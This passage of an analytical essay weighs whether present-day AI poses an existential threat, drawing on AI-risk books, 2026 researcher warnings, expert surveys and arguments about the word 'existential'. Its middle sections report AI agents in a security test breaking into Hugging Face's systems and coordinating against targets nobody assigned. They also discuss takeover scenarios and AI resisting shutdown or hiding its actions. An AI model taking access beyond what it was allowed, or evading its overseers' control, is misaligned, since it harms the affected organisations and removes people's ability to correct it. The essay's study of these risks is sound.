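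There is less evidence about war, and it consists mostly of individual incidents. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fabricated story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel said the story was false, and the dispute did not escalate. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, but he quickly denied it and they kept fighting. Leaders can react to fakes, but they have diplomats, satellites and intelligence services to help check them. A fake would be most dangerous in a crisis that left leaders only minutes to check it.

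Agreement can also be dangerous. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, most Americans believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and a more divided public might have made the war harder to start. If a government controlled every chatbot and news source, its citizens might agree about nearly everything and have no way to discover their mistakes. The reassuring results from Velez and colleagues would not apply there, because people who noticed the bias could not switch to another chatbot.

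Ahmed mentions breakdown, "a new dark age, or even collapse" as possible outcomes. A dark age that eventually ended would not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, and Ahmed does not explain why people would never recover the ability to agree on facts. Europeans had very little reliable news for most of their history, yet they built courts, newspapers and scientific societies.

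## The view that today's AI is not an existential threat

Many of the people who most fear extinction from AI expect the danger to come from systems more capable than those of December 2026, perhaps within a year or two. Other researchers doubt that extinction by AI should be a priority at all, and neither group claims that existing AI could end humanity.

### "If anyone builds it"

The best-known book from the first camp is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built with anything like present methods.

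Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts from how developers make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's output scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't tell from the numbers what the model will pursue in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy. People then invented sweeteners that provide almost none. A model trained to be helpful might likewise come to pursue something that merely went along with helpfulness during training. In a weak system, people can notice and correct the resulting odd behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with the same flaw would use the world's energy and materials for its own purposes, and that people could not stop it.

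Yudkowsky and Soares treat the odd behaviour of existing chatbots as evidence about training methods, not as a threat to everyone's life. They also decline to say when a superintelligence will arrive. They point out that an ice cube in hot water will melt, although nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

Evidence from today's models supports the early steps of this argument much better than the last steps. The models do behave in ways their developers did not intend, but nobody has yet encountered a system too capable for people to stop. The claim that humanity would almost certainly lose to such a system is therefore based only on reasoning.

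### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He was warning about the near future, writing that "These will soon be superhuman systems". He said AI developers sincerely think their work might kill everyone before the decade ends. Five days later the first of his posts had 169 million views, according to the technology blog *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

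Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. As quoted by paddo, he put it slightly more mildly, saying Anthropic had no plan that was "clearly on track".

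Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees at AI companies were generally more worried. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Nathan Lambert (2026) considered assigning even a moderate probability to mass extinction one of the most extreme views of AI risk, and thought such views had spread partly because "fear sells".

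Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its nonprofit board the day after Coxon resigned. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The danger would come from automating AI research. Once AI can do all of it, each improvement provides more and better automated researchers, which can make further improvements. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do this within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

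Christiano's prediction also applies only if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", as Axios quotes it. In that case Christiano expects people to lose control of the superintelligence permanently, and says that most of them could die. By November Christiano was putting the risk of an AI takeover the following year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). A permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe in the strict sense even if people survived it.

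Some people suspected that Hubinger's post was fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. That explanation fits Coxon badly because, as Constantin notes, Coxon left two months before receiving any equity in the company. But sincere estimates can still be inaccurate. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and there is no record of similar events from which to calculate such a number.

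### What Amodei says about present models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". His 2026 essays distinguish more explicitly between present and future systems. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power".

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compared existing AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He thought that AI's ability to find software weaknesses already endangered banks and infrastructure, and that biological risks might soon follow. He added that "there may come a time, perhaps relatively soon" when the most powerful systems look more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and are "a threat to humanity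 rather than 'just' a threat to public safety". By this comparison, existing AI was not yet a threat to humanity.

The next month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave this attack as one of two reasons to slow down, the other being that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. Amodei acknowledged that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argued that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that later systems could do more.

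That would be terrible, but Bostrom and Ćirković suggested a threshold of $10 trillion for a global catastrophe, which is more than ten times as much. Money is an incomplete measure, because losing the internet could also lead to deaths in hospitals and during power cuts. Still, the event Amodei forecasts falls far short of extinction, and March 2027, the earliest date in his forecast, has not arrived.

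Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI, like rolling dice, carries a fixed chance of disaster. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models. He called stopping development infeasible and undesirable, but wanted speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on developing superintelligence. Coxon thinks that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models. This ban would leave existing models in use, which makes sense only if the main danger comes from their successors.

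### A dangerous activity and its products so far

One sentence in Coxon's thread describes the danger of AI development in the present tense: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Someone who accepts this can truthfully say that AI poses an existential risk today, because what companies are doing now may lead to a catastrophe. It does not follow that any existing system could cause one.

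Suppose every company stopped improving its models tonight, but people kept using the existing ones. Most of the danger that Coxon, Christiano and Yudkowsky describe would disappear, but wrongful arrests would continue, people could still lose the habit of making their own judgements, and the harms in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis could still accumulate. Someone who thinks that today's AI is itself the threat should therefore not be much reassured by a halt to development.

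The distinction is less clear if existing models help to build the dangerous ones. Today's AI would then be an existential risk factor, because it would contribute to a catastrophe that it could not cause alone. Its contribution would be much more direct than that of angry social media posts to a pandemic. Christiano's estimate for next year would also be relevant to the dispute about present systems, since existing models do some of the research that would produce next year's AI.

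### The checkpoints argument

The second camp thinks even the future danger is too unlikely to be a global priority. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, bases its case on what an AI would physically need to wipe people out.

They begin with how one species causes the extinction of another. Intelligence is not decisive. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian period changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off many species more intelligent than plants. According to the essay, a species usually does this by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsuming the other species, or by changing its environment. The essay applies each of these to AI:

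- **Competition.** People provide AI with energy, chips and networks, so an AI that killed them would lose what keeps it running. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories were all automatic.
- **Hunting.** AI cannot physically hunt people. It could kill large numbers of them if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build weapons that it could control.
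- **Environment.** AI's carbon emissions were a small part of the total in 2023, and people decide how many data centres to build.

Full automation or a new class of autonomous weapons would take a long time to build. Each major step would be a "checkpoint" where people could see the danger coming and intervene. Richards and colleagues consider the objection that a superintelligence might manipulate people into building these systems for it. They answer that the best protection is to fight the manipulation and fraud that AI already makes possible.

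Robots have improved since 2023, but AI still depends on mines, power grids and chip factories, which need very large numbers of workers. An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. That would deter a system that planned ahead and valued its own survival, as Richards and colleagues presume a superintelligence would. But Amodei describes the agents in the Hugging Face attack as "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group", so self-preservation may be a poor safeguard.

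The argument about checkpoints has held up less well over time. Its examples are physical, but the automation of AI research happens in software, mostly inside a few companies. The essay notes that AI improves faster than robots because digital copying and optimisation are so quick. For the same reason, a system could become far more capable before outsiders saw any change in factories or mines.

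The events of 2026 support the argument in another respect. The Hugging Face attack alarmed people before anyone was hurt, and Coxon thinks it made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down. The attack was a kind of checkpoint that the essay did not predict, though it will reduce the danger only if companies and governments act on it.

### Pascal's wager and the researchers who kept working

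Richards and colleagues also compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If any chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite loss, nobody could justify working on anything else. They point out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, which could also end humanity, because a large impact is so unlikely.

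The comparison with Pascal is a good reply to people who say that the probability doesn't matter, but it doesn't answer Hubinger, because a one-in-ten chance of death within a decade is far larger than a one-in-a-billion chance. Critics of Hubinger need to show that the estimate is much too high.

The essay's main evidence that researchers privately think extinction unlikely was that most kept working on AI and probably did not want governments to control it like nuclear technology. The warnings of September 2026 have badly weakened this inference. Coxon says Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but keep building because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, has said of the companies' work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now". Amodei accepts that AI may eventually need stricter rules than airplanes do.

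### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who examined the political deepfakes of 2024, offer a broader alternative in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

They distinguish between inventing better methods, turning them into products and getting people to use the products. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people change their habits, organisations and laws, and is slowest where mistakes can kill people.

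Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many warnings confuse intelligence with power. An AI system's power depends partly on what people let it control. Developers can restrict its access, monitor it and shut it down even if they have not aligned it perfectly. Companies are also unlikely to put a system in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable in smaller jobs, and a system that pursued its instructions recklessly would probably fail at those.

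The Hugging Face attack shows a gap in this last argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test, though nobody had put them in charge of those computers. Giving AI systems official responsibility gradually offers little protection against a system that takes access for itself. But breaking into a company's computers gave the agents nothing like the power to destroy humanity, which fits the distinction between intelligence and power.

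The evidence on the speed of adoption is also mixed. Amodei writes that by June 2026 AI produced most of the code at leading AI companies, though four years earlier it could hardly program at all. Most of the economy has changed more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But AI companies are the one place where fast adoption could speed up everything else, because these companies develop better AI.

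The essay also made a testable prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. AI has since outperformed elite debaters in text chats, but those chats were about political opinions. The prediction has not been disproved so far, although this result makes it seem less likely to hold.

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagreed about how soon it might arrive, but largely agreed about the systems that existed at the time.

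### Arguments that newer systems have overtaken

In a headline publicising a study in August 2024, the University of Bath said that AI poses no existential threat to humanity. For the study, Lu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to test whether language models develop complex abilities that nobody trained them to have. They concluded that most of these apparent abilities came from memory, knowledge of language and following examples in the prompt. The university took this to mean that such models were controllable and safe.

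The study is now of historical interest. The largest model tested was the size of GPT-3, from 2020. Developers have since deliberately trained models to reason and use tools, so a dangerous ability no longer has to emerge unexpectedly. The study also never supported its headline. One of its leaders, Iryna Gurevych, said in 2024 that the results did not mean AI was no threat at all.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares. It breaks their scenario into three steps: AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to be lethally misaligned. The paper argues that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness in an AI acting on its own, or lethal misalignment that people could not correct. It attributes much of the fear to a speculative investment bubble and considers that fear a distraction from the power of technology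 companies.

Less than a year later, two of these observations needed revision. According to Amodei, AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI at several companies, including Anthropic. The research was not fully automated, so this was at most the start of the first link. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also coordinated against targets nobody had asked them to attack, which is at least a crude form of strategy. No one has observed lethal misalignment that people cannot correct. Though this is good evidence about existing systems, it is poor evidence about future ones, because no one would survive to record a superintelligence killing everyone.

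Bender and Hanna reject the frame for a different reason. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that language models produce plausible text without understanding it, and that predictions of doom exaggerate AI's powers as the companies' advertising does. Whether a model understands anything depends partly on what "understand" means. But a lack of understanding no longer implies that AI is harmless, because agents can break into computers whether or not they understand what they are doing. It is also no longer plausible that AI's powers are mostly advertising. Lambert mentions OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and which mathematicians had struggled with for generations.

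### What surveys have asked experts

Distinguished researchers disagree about this, so naming a few on either side proves little. Surveys are better evidence of what researchers think, provided that readers check which systems the questions were about.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and AI experts | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Medians of 0.38% and 3% |
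| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers, in groups given different wordings | Will *future* AI advances cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power? | Median of 5% |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2025 | 475 people, mostly AI researchers | Would scaling up *current* approaches produce AGI? | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |

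None of these questions asked whether existing systems could end humanity. The only one about current methods asked whether they would lead to AGI, not whether they were dangerous. Citing the 5% as evidence that today's AI is an existential threat therefore misstates what was asked.

The wording also affected the answers. Another group in the AI Impacts survey gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that humans would cause the same disaster by *failing to control* future AI. A disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so at least some of these numbers must be rough guesses.

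Low estimates deserve caution too. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave AI a median 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasters who underestimate progress may also underestimate how soon dangerous systems will arrive, though this mistake is not evidence about whether such systems would kill people.

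Estimates from famous individuals are even harder to compare. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some of them use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton estimates 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess".

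The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts with the support of many governments, said that existing systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios. The report appeared in February, five months before the Hugging Face attack, but Axios gave the same answer after the attack: "We're not there yet." AI would still have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down.

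## Whether the word "existential" is being given a new meaning

Whittaker and Buolamwini call wrongful arrests and refused medical care existential. Most researchers who fear extinction expect it from systems that nobody has built yet. Both groups can be right if they mean different things by the word, but an argument is flawed if it uses one meaning to reach a conclusion that only the other could support.

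### An argument that changes meaning halfway

The suspect argument has three steps:

1. Existential threats deserve exceptional priority.
2. This harm from AI is existential.
3. Therefore, this harm deserves exceptional priority.

If "existential" has the strict sense throughout, Bostrom's case supports step 1. He argues that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of humanity's future, so even a small chance of one matters a great deal. But step 2 is then false of a wrongful arrest. If the word means "existential for the person affected" throughout, step 2 may be true, but step 1 loses its support. A driver on an icy road and a baker whose shop is failing both face existential threats in this sense, and such threats are too common for governments to give them all exceptional priority.

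Both steps seem true only if "existential" has its strict sense in step 1 and its personal sense in step 2, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. Similarly, doctors can treat heart attacks, and a historian with a PhD is a doctor, but it doesn't follow that the historian can treat heart attacks.

The flaw doesn't make the conclusion false. A wrongful arrest may deserve urgent attention because it violates someone's rights, whether or not it is called "existential". Bostrom's table also puts a fatal car crash, a personal threat, in the same column as an existential risk, because neither leaves any chance of recovery. But the case for giving existential risks exceptional priority depends on how much humanity would lose as well as on whether the loss is permanent.

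### Kamala Harris's speech

The best-known example is a speech Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she attended a summit on AI safety. According to the White House transcript, she began with cyberattacks and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often call these existential threats because they could endanger the existence of humanity.

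Harris then turned to harms that AI was already causing and that "to many people, also feel existential". She asked whether it is not existential for a pensioner when a faulty algorithm removes him from his health plan, for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, or for a young father's family when he is imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked the same about democracy when people cannot tell fact from fiction.

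She then proposed, beginning with the word "Accordingly", that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. A listener could hear this as the three-step argument: threats to humanity's existence require global action, the pensioner's loss is also existential, and so it requires global action too.

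But Harris made each change of meaning explicit by saying "for him", "for her" and "for democracy", and she said that the present harms *feel* existential. Her conclusion was also weaker than step 3. She said that governments must manage all these dangers, which requires only that each is serious. She didn't say that a cancelled health plan deserves as much attention as a biological weapon.

Harris was also disputing the meaning of "AI safety". In a 2020 interview quoted in jbkjr's *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch said that people worried about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. As a result, he had heard many people say that self-driving car navigation was not really AI safety. Harris's definition returned "safety" to something like its ordinary meaning, so her speech is better described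 as an open challenge over who gets to use these words than as an equivocation.

Harris's use of "existential" is still loose in places. Even her first example, a weapon that killed millions, is not clearly existential in the strict sense, because humanity could recover from such a global catastrophe. Her other examples vary widely in severity. Losing health care can kill a pensioner, whereas countries have often regained democracy after losing it.

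Newspaper coverage dropped the qualifications. The White House's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, a round-up of press coverage, lists the New York Times headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". That headline comes much closer to equivocation than anything in the speech, because it leaves out whose existence is at stake. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI risks* took her to mean the opposite, that concern about AI had to go beyond "existential" fears. Both papers had a basis for their readings, since Harris had used the word in both ways within about a minute.

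### Which claims the objection affects

The objection doesn't apply equally to everyone who links existing AI with the word "existential".

| Claim | Sense of "existential" | What would be lost | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen: AI makes other catastrophes more likely | Strict, using Ord's definition | Humanity's long-term potential | No |
| Kasirzadeh: AI harms add up to a collapse | Strict, except that the catastrophe need not be one decisive event | Humanity's long-term potential | Only to "decisive" |
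| Kulveit and colleagues: people gradually lose influence | Strict, if the loss is permanent | Control over humanity's future | No, if the loss is permanent |
| Whittaker and Buolamwini: AI already ruins lives | Personal | Life, liberty or livelihood | Yes, if the word is the reason for priority |
| Harris: AI-made falsehoods threaten democracy | Institutional | A working democracy | Yes, for the same reason |
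| Harari and Ahmed: AI damages shared truth | Between institutional and strict | Agreement on facts, perhaps civilisation | Yes, unless a permanent collapse follows |
| Eisikovits and Vallor: AI weakens judgement | Philosophical | Abilities central to being human | Yes, if they claim the priority owed to extinction |

In their second section, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen state that they use Ord's definition of existential risk. They also take the term "existential risk factor" from Ord. The accusation that they change the meaning of "existential" is therefore mistaken.

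Readers can still misuse their work by misreading the word "risk." Kasirzadeh distinguishes four common meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Someone may call AI "an existential risk" to mean that it is one of many possible causes of an existential catastrophe, and a reader may take this to mean that a catastrophe caused by AI is probable. That inference is just as bad, even though "existential" keeps its strict sense.

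Kasirzadeh disagrees with Ord only over whether an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. In the disputed passage, Ord was explaining the usual sense of "catastrophe", so Kasirzadeh departs from him on that word and not on "existential". Ord's own usage is also fairly flexible. In quotations collected by Convergence Analysis, he dates a slow catastrophe such as climate change by its "point of no return", which may come long before the worst effects. He also accepts that an existential catastrophe could happen without any visible disaster, for example if humanity irrevocably gave up further technological progress. He compares this to parents who never educate their child, who may do lasting damage without causing immediate suffering.

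Eisikovits said explicitly that he was using "existential" in its philosophical sense, and the essay's full title, *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, also indicates that he doesn't mean the usual one. Someone who remembers only the first half of the title may still think the loss of judgement is as urgent as extinction, but Eisikovits doesn't argue that.

People who use "existential" strictly can make a similar mistake by shifting the meaning of "AI". In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that papers often start with AI but move quickly to AGI when they discuss machine consciousness or awareness, usually without defining AGI well. This permits an argument with the same flaw as the first one: AI may drive humanity extinct, a chatbot is AI, and so a chatbot may drive humanity extinct.

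Bareis and colleagues are critics of this literature and call many of its scenarios "wishful worries". They also searched only two academic journal databases, in September 2024, though much of the debate is in blogs and books. Still, the shift they describe is easy to find. It occurs whenever someone cites an expert's estimate about superintelligence as evidence about today's products.

### The word is older than Bostrom's definition

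Defenders of the wider senses can reply that Bostrom himself gave the word a new meaning. The strict sense dates from 2002, and politicians had spoken of existential threats to their countries long before that. The philosophical use is older still. In *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of research on existential risk, the chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* traces this use from Schelling and Kierkegaard to Heidegger, Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon. These philosophers began with the experience of a particular person who will die and has to make sense of life before then. Beauvoir and Fanon wrote about how sex and race affect that experience. The chapter concludes that reducing existential risk makes sense only as a response to concrete suffering, such as that caused by racism or economic oppression.

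Given this history, Eisikovits has a good claim to the word, but Harris has a weaker one. A cancelled health plan can be a grave loss without being existential in Kierkegaard's sense. The philosophers also thought about the end of humanity. Kierkegaard opened *Fear and Trembling* in 1843 by imagining generations that replace one another like leaves in a forest, and thirty years later Nietzsche wrote a fable about clever animals who die out when their star cools.

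Bostrom's definition also stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, and Greaves would prefer a different term but keeps "existential" for continuity with earlier discussions. The field has used the word inconsistently. The 2015 IEET essay on problems of definition noted that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge then described existential risks on its website as threats to the existence of the whole species.

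Under Bostrom's wording, even the death of every human being need not count as an existential catastrophe. In an example from the IEET essay, scientists copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copy multiplies, becomes superintelligent and kills everyone, and its descendants then settle the galaxy and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and fulfilled its potential, so on a literal reading no existential catastrophe has occurred. Bostrom would certainly count this outcome as one, which suggests that the definition doesn't fully capture what he had in mind. However, Greaves accepts part of this result, holding that if another intelligent and sentient species replaced humans, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

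So nobody can rule out the wider senses by claiming that the strict one is the word's true meaning. The equivocation objection doesn't depend on that claim, only on the requirement that the word keep the same meaning from step 1 to step 2. The reasons for giving extinction exceptional priority apply to the events Bostrom described, whatever people call them. If he had named them "class X risks", those reasons would be just as good, and nobody would call a wrongful arrest a class X risk for the prisoner's family.

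### Who decides what humanity's potential is?

A different reply is to dispute the strict definition itself. Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to defend longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority), had already written in the IEET essay that no facts could settle what humanity's "potential" is. A transhumanist, who wants technology to take people beyond their biological limits, may think humanity fulfils its potential by becoming more than human, while someone who rejects civilisation may think people would fulfil theirs by returning to hunting and gathering.

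By 2021 Torres had become a critic. *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, an essay Torres published that year in Current Affairs, opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Cambridge centre. Tallinn said that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". The remark is defensible in the strict sense of "existential", because warming could ruin a very large number of lives without ending humanity's prospects. But it sounds like a dismissal of those lives to anyone who takes the word in its everyday sense.

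Torres goes further in *Against longtermism*, warning that putting humanity's "supposed potential" above everything else could make serious harm to actual people more likely. In an interview in Inverse's *The Future of Earth*, Torres worries that someone who believes an existential catastrophe is imminent might feel entitled to use violence to prevent it. This is an objection to step 1 even when "existential" has its strict meaning. It is also a reason not to use the word more widely, because if calling something existential encourages extreme measures, calling more things existential gives people more occasions to take them.

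*Democratising Risk* (2021) makes the most detailed case against the strict definition. Cremer and Kemp, who wrote it, both worked at institutes that study existential risk. They argue that the usual definitions grew out of transhumanism, strong longtermism, and total utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise total well-being. Few people hold all three beliefs. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the much broader family of views that includes utilitarianism.

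These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's 2013 classification, humanity could live fairly and sustainably for a billion years and still suffer an existential catastrophe if it never developed its technology much further. Most people would find it strange to put that future in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Ord avoids some of this by leaving "potential" open. He proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a long time considering what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't tell which risks threaten their potential until they have some idea of what it is. They also think that a definition that seems neutral can hide its author's values. For instance, Ord counts a permanent return to foraging as an existential catastrophe, but they think he doesn't explain why a future without farming must be so much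 worse for people who care mostly about freedom, equality or virtue.

Greaves, who is much more sympathetic to the concept, agrees that values can't be kept out of it. The obvious neutral definition of potential, the best future that is still possible, fails because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could reassemble humanity atom by atom. A workable definition has to consider how likely the various futures are and how good they would be, and people disagree about the second part. Among existing definitions, only those limited to extinction avoid such judgements.

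One answer is that this disagreement matters only in some cases. Cremer and Kemp accept that very different moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, and that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres, adds that many people worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. The field has also changed since Bostrom's first paper. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, by Beard and Torres, describes three waves of research, the first explicitly based on transhumanism.

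Several claims about existing AI depend partly on values. People who prize self-government, for example, may think the comfortable but powerless future that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be as bad as extinction. Ord's examples of possible dystopias include a world that permanently fails to recognise some serious kind of injustice. A permanent, worldwide loss of moral judgement, an extreme version of what Vallor fears, could lead to such a world. The strict definition can therefore cover more of the philosophical claims than its defenders often notice, provided that the loss is permanent.

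Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can separate existential risks from other global catastrophes. Economists struggle to predict a country's output a year ahead, so it would be surprising if anyone could say which disasters will alter the whole human future. This is a good reason not to be too confident that a present harm has no existential consequences, but it can't be a reason to call the harm existential. If unpredictable consequences were enough, every action would count as existential. Greaves points out that even helping a stranger across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to a permanent tyranny a century later.

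None of these criticisms supports calling a wrongful arrest existential. Cremer and Kemp want more distinctions, and suggest studying extinction risks and catastrophic risks as scientific subjects, separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. If "potential" is too vague or too partisan, the natural remedy is to limit "existential" to extinction, which would make the word even less applicable to Harris's pensioner.

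### The cost of a wider meaning

If "existential" comes to mean "very grave for someone", people will need another word for losses from which humanity can never recover. "Extinction" leaves out permanent tyranny, and "global catastrophe" includes recoverable disasters. Convergence Analysis warns of "concept creep", in which a term gradually spreads to related things until it no longer distinguishes them. The distinction matters in practice because governments can plan to rebuild after a disaster that allows recovery but have to prevent one that doesn't. A new word might not keep its meaning either, because people would have the same reason to borrow it once it attracted money and attention.

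Critch would give up more of the word's meaning to make it clearer. As jbkjr explains, he prefers to use "existential risk" only for extinction and "societal-scale risks" for other terrible outcomes, because he doesn't want researchers to split into camps over whether some dreadful future is worse than extinction. In a 2020 paper, Critch and David Krueger wrote that "Deployments of present-day AI technologies do not present existential risks". That claim was about the AI of 2020, and it was much easier to make because the word had only one meaning. Under his definition, however, a permanent AI takeover that left people alive would no longer be an existential catastrophe.

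Using "existential" narrowly can also cause misunderstanding. Convergence Analysis stresses that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant, but many people will hear it that way, as the reactions to Hinton and Tallinn show. Researchers can reduce this problem by saying "could not cause extinction" when that is what they mean, because the phrase describes the limit of the danger without seeming to say that some victims matter less than others.

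Not everyone who works on present harms wants to use the word "existential". *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares several organisations' visions of AI, including that of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google. The institute's vision is about fairness and redistributing power, and it neither fears AI as an existential threat nor celebrates it as a source of growth. A few of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed also suggest starting with whatever needs protection, such as human rights or autonomy. One of them bases AI safety on rights such as life, property and freedom from torture, which apply to a recommendation system as well as to a superintelligence. Under this approach, a wrongful arrest matters because of the harm to the person arrested, so there is no need to compare it with human extinction.

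### The claims without the word

Each claim can do without "existential", and some lose more than others when it goes.

- **Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen.** Existing AI makes it more likely that a war, a pandemic or another disaster will end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The claim loses nothing, and its weak point is still the missing numbers.
- **Kasirzadeh.** Many smaller harms from AI could weaken societies until a shock causes a collapse from which they never recover. This also loses nothing. Without the technical term, it is easier to see how much depends on "never".
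- **Whittaker and Buolamwini.** AI systems have helped to put innocent people in jail and can deprive others of care, work or housing, so governments should act now. The documented arrests support the first part well. The second part now has to rest on people's rights and on the low cost of some remedies.
- **Harris, Harari and Ahmed.** AI-made falsehoods could make it so hard to agree on facts that elections stop working, and perhaps that societies can't respond to disasters. This is a prediction that researchers can test, and the evidence so far supports only a mild version of it.
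- **Eisikovits and Vallor.** People who leave their decisions to AI may become worse at making them and live poorer lives as a result. What remains is a claim about what makes a life good. It can be important even if humanity survives for another million years.

The claim that today's AI is already an existential threat changes the most when "existential" is given a new meaning. In the strict sense, it means there is a substantial chance that the systems of December 2026 will end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. A wrongful arrest, a fake video or a badly written student essay can't establish that, however serious each may be.

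## Whether people could use today's AI to cause a global catastrophe

In its most literal form, the claim is that a person or government could use an existing AI system to kill enough people to threaten humanity. Axios lists this as one of two paths that experts fear, along with people losing control of AI. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) collects headlines that frightened people in the summer of 2026, including "AI Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons".

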